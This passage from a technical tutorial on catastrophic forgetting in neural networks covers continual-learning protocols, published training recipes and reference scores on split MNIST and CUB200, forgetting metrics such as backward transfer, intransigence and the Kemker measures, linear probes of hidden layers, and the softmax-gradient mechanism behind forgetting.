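1. Pick a random seed and give the network its starting weights. For both the digits and the birds, Tadros and colleagues drew them uniformly from the range −0.02 to 0.02.
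2. Train on task 1 only. Shuffle its images, and leave out the images of every other task.
3. Stop training and test the network on every task, including those it has not trained on yet. Record one accuracy per task.
4. Keep the weights as they are and train on task 2 only.
5. Test on every task again, and continue in the same way to the last task.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with other seeds and with the tasks in other orders.
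7. For the joint run, start a new network and train it for the same total number of steps, but draw each batch from all the classes. Test it on the same images.

The length of training should be fixed in advance, because using test accuracy to decide when to stop lets the test images influence the training. Some of the methods that Kemker and colleagues compared do this.

Researchers do the joint run in two ways. Van de Ven and Tolias trained on the data of all tasks so far, so the first stage used only 0s and 1s, the second used the digits 0 to 3, and only the last used all ten digits. Van de Ven (2021) draws from all classes from the first step, as in step 7 above. The choice seems to matter little on the digits. Training on all tasks so far reached 97.94% in the class-incremental test, and van de Ven and colleagues later got 98.17% by mixing all ten digits throughout, with the same network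 size and number of steps.

A method can score below the sequential run or above the joint run, although many papers call these runs the lower and upper bounds. When Tadros and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, one protective method finished at 91.29%, above the joint run's 90.05%. On the two halves of CUB200, elastic weight consolidation scored 0% on the first half and 63.85% on the second, worse on both than training with no protection.

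### Two published recipes

The table gives the settings that Tadros and colleagues used in 2022 and those that van de Ven and Tolias used in 2019. An epoch is one pass through a task's training images.

| | Tadros and colleagues, digit pairs | Tadros and colleagues, bird halves | van de Ven and Tolias, digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 784-1200-1200-10 | 2048-350-300-200 | 784-400-400-10 (two output units in the domain-incremental test) |
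| Optimiser | Gradient descent, momentum 0.5 | Gradient descent, momentum 0.5 | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.065 | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Dropout | 0.2 | 0.25 | None listed |
| Batch size | 100 | Not given | 128 |
| Training per task | 10 epochs | 50 epochs | 2,000 steps |
| Repetitions | 5, with different task orders | Not given separately | 20 |

All three networks use ReLU hidden units and the cross-entropy loss. Tadros and colleagues also left out the bias, the constant that a unit normally adds to its weighted sum, because this makes the network easier to convert for their sleep phase.

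Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. It has to be off during testing. Momentum makes each step depend on the previous ones as well as on the current batch. In its usual form, with a setting of 0.5, the update is

$$v \leftarrow 0.5\,v + \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, v$$

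If the gradient stays the same for many steps, $v$ grows to twice the gradient, so the weight moves twice as fast as it would without momentum. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones.

The two digit recipes differ in the amount of training. Ten epochs on one pair take about 1,200 steps at 100 images per batch. Van de Ven and Tolias train for 2,000 steps of 128 images, or about 21 epochs.

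For CUB200, Tadros and colleagues list two learning rates, one for each task, so the network probably trained on the first hundred species at 0.1 and on the second hundred at 0.01. Smaller steps in the second task would help protect what the network learned in the first, although it still forgot nearly all of it. Tadros and colleagues do not specify which rate they used for the joint run.

### The reference scores

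| Experiment | Sequential (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| van de Ven and Tolias, digit pairs, task-incremental | 87.19 | 99.66 |
| van de Ven and Tolias, digit pairs, domain-incremental | 59.21 | 98.42 |
| van de Ven and Tolias, digit pairs, class-incremental | 19.90 | 97.94 |
| Tadros and colleagues, digit pairs, class-incremental | 19.49 | 98.02 |
| Tadros and colleagues, birds, first half | 5.32 | 85.49 |
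| Tadros and colleagues, birds, second half | 95.41 | 79.15 |

In van de Ven and Tolias's runs, scores on the easiest and hardest tests differ by less than two points after joint training and by 67 points after sequential training. The three tests are therefore about equally easy for a network that sees all the digits together, and they differ mainly in how much forgetting they expose.

The class-incremental digit scores are useful for checking new code because two groups got almost the same pair of numbers with different networks, optimisers and amounts of training. In Lillo and Cheney's 2026 experiments, every network without stored images still fell to near chance.

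### Why the digits end near 20%

MNIST's 10,000 test images include 974 of the digit 8 and 1,009 of the digit 9, so a network that labels only these two digits correctly can score at most 19.83%. Tadros and colleagues' 19.49% is just below this maximum.

Van de Ven and Tolias's 19.90% can be slightly above the ceiling for an average over images because they averaged over the five tasks instead. Each pair then counts for a fifth, however many test images it has, so a network that gets only the last pair right can score up to 20%. If their network got every earlier digit wrong, it got 99.5% of the 8s and 9s right.

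The difficulty of the images hardly affects this result. Tadros and colleagues also split Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, into five pairs of classes. The joint scores were 87.86% and 72.43%, far below the 98.02% for digits, but the sequential scores were 19.67% and 19.01%. Both datasets have equal numbers of test images per class, so a network that classified only the last pair correctly would again score 20%. When they trained a network on all of MNIST and then all of Fashion-MNIST, the sequential score was 47.18%, close to the 50% it would get by classifying every Fashion-MNIST image correctly and no MNIST images correctly.

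A score of about 20% shows little more than that the network learned the last pair and forgot the others. The score can't fall much further unless the network also fails on the last pair. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as between 19.49% and 19.90%, reflect how well the network learned the last pair and how the researchers calculated the average.

### Why the second half of the birds scores higher

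The sequential network scores 16 points higher than the joint network on the second half of CUB200, probably because it almost never predicts species from the first half.

Suppose the joint network receives a photograph of a raven, a species from the second half, and assigns a logit of 6 to the raven class and 6.5 to a crow class from the first half. It wrongly predicts the crow. In the sequential network, later training has lowered the crow logit to, say, −2, so a raven logit of 6 is enough for a correct prediction. The sequential network also classifies most crows as ravens or other second-half species, which is why it scores 5% on the first half.

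If confusion between the halves accounts for the whole gap, the joint network mislabels about one in six second-half photographs as first-half species, which is a large share. The sparrows and warblers most resemble other species in their own half, so they should be about as hard to tell apart in either run. Part of the gain may come from the training itself, since the sequential network spent its last 50 epochs on the second-half species alone, while the joint network had to find weights that suited all 200.

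To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could restrict the trained joint network's predictions to species 101 to 200. If its accuracy on the second half rose to about 95%, competition from the first half would explain the gap.

The same effect appears on the digits but is smaller. The joint network already gets about 98% right, so removing the eight other digits as possible answers can add at most about two points.

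### The unexplained bird scores

Tadros and colleagues' joint scores on CUB200 average about 82% over the two halves, while the network that Kemker and colleagues trained on all 200 species scored 62.1%. The 20-point gap needs explaining, particularly because the two experiments look so similar.

Network size is an unlikely cause. Tadros and colleagues' network falls within the range Kemker and colleagues searched, which covered two or three hidden layers of 32 to 4,096 units each and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If a network of about that size could reach 82% on Kemker and colleagues' data, their search should have come closer to that accuracy. Dropout and the other training settings may have helped Tadros and colleagues somewhat, but a 20-point gain from them would be large.

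The features don't seem to differ either. In *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the same work, Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019) described their bird features as those used in previous research on forgetting, and cited Kemker and Kanan. The scoring rule is an unlikely explanation, because mean-per-class accuracy and ordinary accuracy are usually close on CUB200.

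Kemker and colleagues used the standard division into training and test images. In their methods section, Tadros and colleagues give the numbers of training and test images for MNIST but not for CUB200. In their 2020 abstract, the group mentions about 30 images per species, which fits both the training set of the 2011 version and the full 2010 version.

*Sleeping Networks* (Tadros, 2022), the first author's doctoral thesis, gives the same bird scores and the same description of the data. A larger training share would raise accuracy, though probably not by 20 points. Overlap between training and test images could raise it much more, but nothing in the published descriptions shows such overlap.

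In the sequential run, a small classifier trained on frozen features reached 95.41% on the second half, whose 100 species include all the sparrows and warblers. Choosing among 100 species is easier than choosing among 200, but removing the first half does little to make the sparrows easier to tell apart. Whatever raised the joint scores probably raised this one too, so a cause in the data is more likely than one in the joint run alone.

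The cause of the discrepancy remains unknown. The group's code and data are on GitHub, and rerunning the same network on the standard division would show whether the division is responsible. Until then, the bird scores can safely be compared with each other but not with those of Kemker and colleagues. The forgetting is not in doubt, because the drop from about 85% to 5% on the first half is far larger than the discrepancy.

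### Choices that change the result

The number of epochs affects the joint score much more than the sequential score. In his thesis, Tadros reports the digit experiment with two epochs per task instead of ten and the same layers, learning rate and dropout. The joint score was 94.19%, almost four points lower than with ten epochs, while the sequential score was almost unchanged at 19.26%. Two epochs are enough for the network to learn a pair of digits and forget the previous pairs, but not to reach the ten-epoch score when it trains on all ten digits together.

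Tadros chose two epochs because a network reached its best score on a single task by then, but he later found that some remedies needed longer. With ten epochs, the score rose from 56.32% to 77.04% for orthogonal weight modification, which allows weights to change only in directions that should not affect the response to old images. Choosing the training length to suit an unprotected network can therefore make a remedy look much worse than it is.

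The number of seeds matters most in the tests where forgetting is partial. Van de Ven and Tolias report the standard error of each average, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. With 20 runs, multiplying by $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ recovers the standard deviation:

| Test, sequential run | Average (%) | Standard error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
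| Task-incremental | 87.19 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 59.21 | 2.04 | 9.1 |
| Class-incremental | 19.90 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A single run of the domain-incremental test could easily score 50% or 68%, so a remedy that beats one sequential run by ten points may have had no effect. In the class-incremental test, one seed is almost enough to establish the lower reference score, but a remedy needs more, because scores can vary more between seeds when a network retains part of its old tasks.

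Task order also changes the sequential score, even if the network forgets everything but the last pair. The digits don't have equal numbers of test images, so if accuracy is an average over images, the ceiling depends on which pair comes last:

| Last pair | Test images | Highest score from this pair alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 2,115 | 21.15 |
| 2/3 | 2,042 | 20.42 |
| 4/5 | 1,874 | 18.74 |
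| 6/7 | 1,986 | 19.86 |
| 8/9 | 1,983 | 19.83 |

A network trained last on 0/1 can score 2.4 points more than one trained last on 4/5 without remembering any more of the earlier pairs. Tadros and colleagues report a score of 19.49%, averaged over five runs with different task orders, with a standard deviation of 0.002. That standard deviation must be a fraction, equal to 0.2 percentage points, because 0.002 of a point would be a fifth of one test image. If each run had ended on a different pair, the standard deviation would be 0.8 or 0.9 points. So either they averaged accuracy over tasks, which removes the effect, or most of their runs ended on pairs with similar maximum scores.

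Order has a larger effect on networks that keep some of what they learned. With the sleep phase after each task, Tadros and colleagues' networks averaged 48.47% on the digits, with a standard deviation of 5 points over the five runs. Krishnan and colleagues' best result with an earlier version of the method was about 70%, with the pairs in the order 4/5, 6/7, 2/3, 0/1, 8/9. The two versions differ in some details, so order may not explain the whole difference, but a score from the best order is not comparable to an average over orders.

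There is less evidence on the optimiser and dropout. Kemker and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, which found that the choice of training algorithm affected forgetting more than the type of hidden unit did. On the digit pairs, both recipes end near 20% in the class-incremental test, so neither Adam nor momentum with dropout prevents the collapse. Their influence would be easier to see in the task-incremental test, where an unprotected network still averages about 84% on the first four pairs, assuming it gets almost all of the last pair right. Anyone who uses Adam should also record whether its running averages restart at each new task, because if they don't, the first steps on a new pair still depend on gradients from the old one.

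The last choice is which output units enter the loss. Van de Ven and Tolias apply softmax only to the units they call active, and training changes only those units' logits. In the task-incremental test, the active units are the two for the current pair. In the domain-incremental test, both output units are always active. In the class-incremental test, the units for all digits seen so far are active, four during the second task and ten during the fifth.

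Suppose a network in its second task sees a 2 and gives a logit of 3 to class 0, 1 to class 1, 2 to class 2, and 0 to the rest. The loss depends heavily on which units count:

| Units in the loss | Probability of class 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.881 | 0.13 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.237 | 1.44 |
| All ten | 0.199 | 1.62 |

When the loss includes only the current pair, the network already does well on this image, and nothing lowers the high logit for class 0. In the other two cases, training lowers that logit, which is a large part of why the network forgets the old digits.

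Tadros and colleagues evaluated the loss "solely on the task being presented to the network", which could mean that the loss covered only the current task's images or only that task's output units. Tadros's thesis suggests the first reading. In it, Tadros explains that when the network trains on 2 and 3, the units for 0 and 1 have to stay inactive for the loss to be low, which is true only if the softmax includes those units. The near-total forgetting in their sequential run also fits this reading. The ambiguity makes the run hard to reproduce, because the same network, data and number of epochs can give quite different scores under the two readings.

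## Measuring how much was forgotten

A low final score can mean that the network forgot the early tasks or never learned them properly. To tell these apart, researchers test the network on every task after each round of training and keep all the scores.

### The accuracy matrix

Entry $a(k,j)$ of the accuracy matrix is the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed this matrix when most papers reported only an average over all tasks.

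In the constructed matrix below, each pair of digits reaches 99.5% right after training and drops to 0 when the next pair arrives.

| After training on | 0/1 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 6/7 | 8/9 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 99.5 | | | | | 99.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 99.5 | | | | 49.8 |
| 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | | | 33.2 |
| 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | | 24.9 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 19.9 |

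Real results look much like this. When Cook and colleagues trained a Hopfield network on the five pairs without protection against forgetting, accuracy on each pair fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next, and average accuracy at the end was 19.4%.

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}a(T,j)=\frac{0+0+0+0+99.5}{5}=19.9$$

The average over the whole sequence takes the mean of each row, counting only the tasks seen so far, and then averages those means:

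$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}A_k=\frac{99.5+49.75+33.17+24.88+19.9}{5}=45.4$$

A paper could report either 45.4% or 19.9% as "average accuracy", although both describe the same network. The first term in the average over the sequence is always high, which raises the result. With only two tasks, a network that learns each to 99.5% and completely forgets the first would still average about 75%.

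Neither average measures forgetting directly. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined a forgetting measure for this purpose. For each old task, it takes the best accuracy the network ever had and subtracts the present accuracy, then averages the differences:

$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le l<T}a(l,j)-a(T,j)\Big)=99.5$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, backward transfer, compares the present accuracy with the accuracy right after training on the task:

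$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a(T,j)-a(j,j)\big)=-99.5$$

Backward transfer is negative if later training hurt the old tasks and positive if it helped. In the constructed matrix, it differs from the forgetting measure only in sign, because accuracy on each pair peaks right after training on that pair. The two measures also differ in size if accuracy on an old task temporarily improves during later training. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%. The forgetting measure is 30 points, but backward transfer is only −20 because it ignores the temporary gain.

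Backward transfer is easier to connect to the final average. Cook and colleagues use the name learning accuracy for the mean of the diagonal, which shows how well the network did on each task right after training on it. The definitions then give

$$A_T=\text{learning accuracy}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}$$

For the constructed matrix, this is $99.5-0.8\times 99.5=19.9$.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each with the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the final average was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, they were 43% and −40 points. The formula gives a learning accuracy of about 61% for one pass and 81% for five, so the network forgot less after one pass partly because it had learned less.

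Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also defined forward transfer, which compares a network's accuracy on a task just before training on it with the accuracy of a network with random weights. This measure is of little use in the class-incremental test, where a network trained only on the digits 0 to 3 will almost never predict 4 or 5.

### How an average hides forgetting

A final average can be misleading, as the results on the two halves of CUB200 show. The table gives the accuracies that Tadros and colleagues reported after both tasks, with the average added. Sleep replay consolidation (SRC) is their sleep phase, in which noise drives the network and a local rule adjusts its weights. The replay runs mixed 0.75% of the old data into training on the new task.

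| Method | First half (%) | Second half (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 85.49 | 79.15 | 82.3 |
| SRC | 63.2 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| Sequential training | 5.32 | 95.41 | 50.4 |
| Replay and SRC | 56.55 | 38.05 | 47.3 |
| Replay | 42.32 | 51.49 | 46.9 |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 71.4 | 21.5 | 46.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.0 | 63.85 | 31.9 |

The average accuracies of SRC and sequential training are only four points apart, but the sequential network is almost useless on the first hundred species, while the SRC network gets a large share of both halves right. Sequential training has no protection against forgetting, yet its average accuracy is higher than that of four of the five remedies in the table.

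Ranking the methods by accuracy on their weaker half gives a more sensible order, with SRC first among the remedies at 45.4% and sequential training near the bottom at 5.32%. This criterion doesn't suit every purpose, since a user who only photographs species from the second half would prefer the sequential network. It is safest to publish both accuracies, and ideally the whole accuracy matrix, because the forgetting measure, for example, also needs the accuracy on the first half before training on the second began.

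### The Kemker measures

Kemker and colleagues used three measures, one for old classes, one for new classes and one for all classes seen so far. Their protocol, with a base set of half the classes and then one class at a time, takes 6 training sessions on MNIST and 101 on CUB200. After session $s$, let $b_s$ be the accuracy on the base set, $n_s$ the accuracy on the class just learned, and $c_s$ the accuracy on all classes so far. Let $J$ be the accuracy of a plain network trained on all the data at once. With $S$ sessions, the measures are

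$$\Omega_{base}=\frac{\sum_{s=2}^{S} b_s}{(S-1)\,J},\qquad \Omega_{new}=\frac{\sum_{s=2}^{S} n_s}{S-1},\qquad \Omega_{all}=\frac{\sum_{s=2}^{S} c_s}{(S-1)\,J}$$

A score of 1 for $\Omega_{base}$ means that the network did as well on the base set as joint training would.

On the CUB200 halves, where there is only one later session, $\Omega_{base}$ is $5.32/85.49=0.06$ for sequential training and $63.2/85.49=0.74$ for SRC, a clear difference that was not apparent in the average.

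Kemker and colleagues compared a plain network with five remedies, each representing a different approach:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.
- PathNet trains a separate route through the network for each session.
- GeppNet stores all its training data and replays it.
- GeppNet+STM adds a short-term memory, whose contents it replays in a sleep phase.
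- The fixed expansion layer (FEL) lets only a few hidden units respond to each input.

PathNet can't be evaluated on this class-incremental test, so it has no scores here. The last two rows of the table are calculated for two extreme cases, assuming joint accuracies of about 98% on MNIST and 62% on CUB200.

| Method | MNIST $\Omega_{base}$ | MNIST $\Omega_{new}$ | MNIST $\Omega_{all}$ | CUB200 $\Omega_{base}$ | CUB200 $\Omega_{new}$ | CUB200 $\Omega_{all}$ |
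|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.181 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| EWC | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| GeppNet | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.585 |
| GeppNet+STM | 0.919 | 0.599 | 0.824 | 0.727 | 0.232 | 0.626 |
| FEL | 0.451 | 1.000 | 0.439 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.361 |
| Always answers the newest class | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Stops learning after the base set | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

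The plain network almost always answered with the newest class, so its perfect $\Omega_{new}$ is a sign of failure. EWC did no better on the digits. On the birds, it learned none of the new species, yet still lost about nine tenths of its accuracy on the base set.

GeppNet best balanced remembering old classes with learning new ones on both datasets. On CUB200, however, it used 53 MB, compared with 4 MB for the plain network, and took 1,123 minutes to train instead of 15.

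The last row shows a weakness of $\Omega_{all}$. A network that matched joint training on the first hundred species and then stopped learning would score 0.69 on the birds, higher than every method tested, because the base set makes up most of the classes for most of the experiment. For the same reason, GeppNet+STM scores above GeppNet on this measure, even though it learned the new species much less well. The base set has less influence on the digits, where GeppNet scores 0.922 and a network that stopped learning would score 0.65. Values of $\Omega_{all}$ are therefore best compared after looking at $\Omega_{base}$ and $\Omega_{new}$.

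Later experiments have mostly confirmed the poor result for EWC in class-incremental tests. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports 19.80% on the five digit pairs, and 19.76% when the network had all ten output units in its loss from the start. Tadros and colleagues got 20.37%. Chaudhry and colleagues got a much higher 55.8% with a more efficient version of EWC, although their plain network also scored unusually high. Replay has continued to do well. Cook and colleagues reached 85.6% on the digit pairs by storing and replaying old images, compared with 91.7% for joint training of the same kind of network.

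EWC's results depend heavily on the kind of task. Kemker and colleagues also trained networks on bird photographs and then on sound recordings, or in the reverse order. EWC averaged 0.913 on $\Omega_{all}$ in these experiments, the best of all the methods, compared with 0.087 in the class-by-class experiment. Their explanation is that EWC suits tasks whose features overlap little.

### Where the wrong answers go

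A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers the network gave, while accuracy gives only the share of correct ones. The matrix has one row per true class and one column per predicted class. Each cell counts the test images with that combination, so correct answers lie on the diagonal.

The example below shows what a network might do after training on 0/1 and then 2/3. The row totals are the real numbers of MNIST test images, and the other numbers are invented.

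| True digit | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 280 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 610 | 525 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,025 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1,002 |

The first two columns are empty because the network assigns every old digit to the latest pair. Tadros and colleagues' network did the same after its second pair. After all five pairs, an unprotected network would fill only the columns for 8 and 9.

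If the network had instead labelled every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its accuracy on the old pair would still be zero, but for a different reason. In the table above, the network may still be able to tell a 0 from a 1, and limiting its answers to those two digits would show whether it can. In the swapped case, the same limit would leave accuracy at zero.

The full confusion matrix for CUB200 has 40,000 cells, too many to read individually. A researcher can sum them into four blocks, based on which half contains the bird's true species and which half contains the species the network chose. Grouping the cells by bird family would show whether the network confuses a crow mainly with ravens or with any second-half species.

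The forgetting measure can also miss changes in individual answers. If later training fixes 50 mistakes on an old task and causes 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same and the measure is zero. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that a plain difference in accuracy is not the best way to measure forgetting and proposes tracking how the confusion of each sample changes when a new task arrives.

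### Three reasons a score falls

Average accuracy can fall as tasks accumulate because the network loses knowledge, has more classes to choose from, or fails to learn the new task. Measuring each cause requires a different comparison.

The effect of extra classes shows up in joint training too, where the network has forgotten nothing. If $a^*(k,j)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ of a network trained jointly on tasks 1 to $k$, the fall in accuracy on an old task splits into two parts:

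$$a(j,j)-a(k,j)=\big[a(j,j)-a^*(k,j)\big]+\big[a^*(k,j)-a(k,j)\big]$$

The first part is roughly the accuracy lost to having more classes, and the second is the accuracy lost to training in sequence. Suppose Tadros and colleagues' sequential network scored 95% on the first half of the birds right after learning it, about the same as its later score on the second half. Its accuracy would then have fallen by about 90 points. Joint training scored 85%, so about 10 of those points would come from the extra species and 80 from training in sequence. On the digits, the extra classes lowered accuracy by only a point or two.

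Failure to learn the new task appears on the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. Chaudhry and colleagues call it intransigence and measure it by comparing joint training on all the tasks so far with the sequential network's accuracy on its latest task:

$$I_k=a^*(k,k)-a(k,k)$$

They trained networks on the five digit pairs and reported all three measures, given here in percent and percentage points.

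| Network | Final average (%) | Forgetting (points) | Intransigence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, task-incremental | 90.3 | 12 | 0.07 |
| Plain, class-incremental | 38.0 | 62 | 29 |
| EWC variant, class-incremental | 55.8 | 8 | 77 |
| Plain with ten stored images per old digit, class-incremental | 73.7 | 30 | 3 |
| EWC variant with the same stored images, class-incremental | 79.7 | 14 | 22 |

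The EWC variant without stored images forgot the least of any network in the table, largely because it did not learn the last pair. Its intransigence was 77 points, meaning that it got only about a fifth of the 8s and 9s right at the end. Storing ten images per old digit cut the intransigence to 22 points and raised the final average by 24 points.

The plain network's 38% is about twice what other groups report for sequential training on this test. Its training loss probably covered only the current pair's output units. That would leave the old digits' logits high, so the network would still classify some old digits correctly but would also mistake some 8s and 9s for old digits. The intransigence of 29 points is consistent with this.

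Intransigence can also be negative, which Chaudhry and colleagues interpret as positive forward transfer, meaning that earlier tasks helped with the new one. This interpretation can be wrong. Intransigence on the second half of CUB200 is −16 points, but probably because the sequential network almost never predicted the first hundred species, not because learning them had helped.

### What the hidden layers still hold

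None of these measures shows whether the network has lost the knowledge behind its old answers. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. If the hidden units that feed the output layer swap places, the output layer applies its weights to the wrong units and accuracy collapses, but the hidden layers still hold the same information as before.

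Researchers test for this with a linear probe:

1. Freeze all the weights below the output layer.
2. Run the old task's training images through the network and record the activity of the last hidden layer. In van de Ven and colleagues' digit network, this gives 400 numbers per image.
3. Train a new output layer on these numbers and the old labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the old task's test images.

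Because it needs labelled images of the old task, the probe is a diagnostic tool and not a remedy. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, use it to separate two kinds of forgetting. Writing $a_{probe}$ for the accuracy of the probe, they define

$$\text{shallow forgetting}=a(k,j)-a(j,j),\qquad \text{deep forgetting}=a_{probe}(k,j)-a_{probe}(j,j)$$

As with backward transfer, a negative number means a loss. A network with large shallow forgetting and little deep forgetting still has useful features for the old task, but its output layer no longer uses them properly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CUB200, replaying a small number of old images protected the features, but preserving the accuracy of the network's answers took many more. Pre-trained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

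In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an 18-layer image classifier from random weights on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. They used no protection against forgetting, and accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. They also probed the outputs of the network's four blocks of layers before and after training on the other nine tasks.

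| Probe on | After task 1 (%) | After task 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| Block 2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Block 3 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Block 4 | 61.6 | 46.8 |

Almost all the damage is in the last block. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a new output layer on the frozen network and recovered 41.5% accuracy. They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access knowledge that the network still has.

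The results support a weaker version of this claim. The last block lost about a quarter of its probe accuracy, so some information disappeared or at least became harder to read. The comparison between 46.8% and zero also exaggerates how much the network could still do. A score of zero almost certainly means that the network was choosing among all 100 classes, while the probe seems to have chosen among only the ten from the first task, so part of the gap comes from comparing a class-incremental test with a task-incremental one. The recovery figure is also uncertain. Trivedi and Melwani say that the new output layer restored 75.7% of the original accuracy, but they give that original accuracy as 54.8% in one place and 63.0% in another, and the higher figure would reduce the recovery to 66%.

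*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also found partial loss in experiments that split CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet into two tasks. Realigning the network's features with a linear map recovered most of the accuracy on the first task. Recovery was incomplete for every training method tested except Learning without Forgetting, so misalignment can't fully explain the forgetting.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the network has retained anything from a task, because general-purpose features can be enough for a new output layer to learn the task from scratch. Lanzillotta and colleagues' results support this concern. They compared old classes with classes the network had never trained on, along the directions in feature space that separate the current classes. Soon after a change of task, the average features of the old classes had almost no component left in those directions, like those of the unseen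 classes. A trace of the old classes can survive in other directions, where a probe can still find it.

The natural control is a network that never trained on the old task. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses one to study unlearning, in which researchers deliberately make a network forget a class. Four unlearning methods reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to 0.02% or less, but a probe still recovered between 70% and 83% accuracy. The study compares such scores with those of a network retrained without the class, because even that network's features may help a probe recognise it.

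This control is essential for the digits. A linear classifier gets about 92% of MNIST right from the raw pixels, so a probe on almost any hidden layer will score well. For the birds, the frozen ResNet-50 features already separate the species well, even before the small classifier is trained. Probes on the classifier's two trained layers should therefore be compared with a probe on its 2,048 input features, which can't change during training.

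Zhu and Jin measured the hidden layers without a probe, using their effective rank, which is high when a layer's activity varies in many independent directions and low when it varies in only a few. They found that effective rank was strongly related to forgetting on the digit pairs and CIFAR-100. Computing it doesn't require labels, but that also means it can't show whether the remaining variation helps distinguish a 0 from a 1.

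## Why training on new classes destroys the old ones

While a network trains on 2s and 3s, its output layer learns to give every other digit a low logit, and its hidden layers change to suit the new pair. The change in the output layer follows from softmax and the cross-entropy loss, and it can cause forgetting by itself.

### What a training step does to an absent class

For a single image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With the softmax formula written out, this becomes

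$$L=-z_{\text{correct}}+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of the second term with respect to any logit $z_c$ is the probability $p_c$. The first term contributes −1, but only for the correct class. The slope of the whole loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=p_c-y_c$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.

Take again the network that sees a 2 in its second task and gives its highest logit to 0. The slopes for the four digits so far are in the last column:

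| Digit | Logit | $p$ | $y$ | $p-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.644 | 0 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 2 (correct) | 2 | 0.237 | 1 | −0.763 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so on an image of a 2, the logit for 2 rises and the other three fall. The logit for 0 falls most because the network wrongly gives 0 the highest probability. During the second task, the target $y_0$ is 0 at every step, so no example pushes that logit back up. In shuffled training, images of 0s would do so.

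The slopes in the last column always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one $y$ is 1. The outputs for the current classes therefore gain, in total, as much as the outputs for the absent classes lose.

A logit depends on the activity of the last hidden layer. If $h$ is the list of those activities and $w_c$ the list of weights from the hidden units to class $c$, then $z_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$, where the dot means multiplying unit by unit and adding up, and $b_c$ is the class's constant. The slopes for the weights and the constant are

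$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}=p_c-y_c$$

One step on a new image therefore subtracts $\eta\,p_{old}\,h_{new}$ from the weights of an old class. This changes the old class's logit on one of its own images by

$$\Delta z_{old}=-\eta\,p_{old}\,(h_{new}\cdot h_{old})$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two images. It is large if they strongly activate the same hidden units and zero if they share no active units. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, derive the same slopes and point out that ReLU activity is never negative. The overlap is therefore never negative, so a training step on a 2 can lower the logit for 0 on an image of a 0 but cannot raise it. The constant acts like a hidden unit that is active for every image, so a network with constants always has some overlap.

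Lin and colleagues' measurements fit the zero-sum rule. They trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50 while replaying 5,000 stored images of the first group. Even with this replay, the constants at the end averaged −0.22 for the old classes and +0.22 for the new ones.

### A worked example

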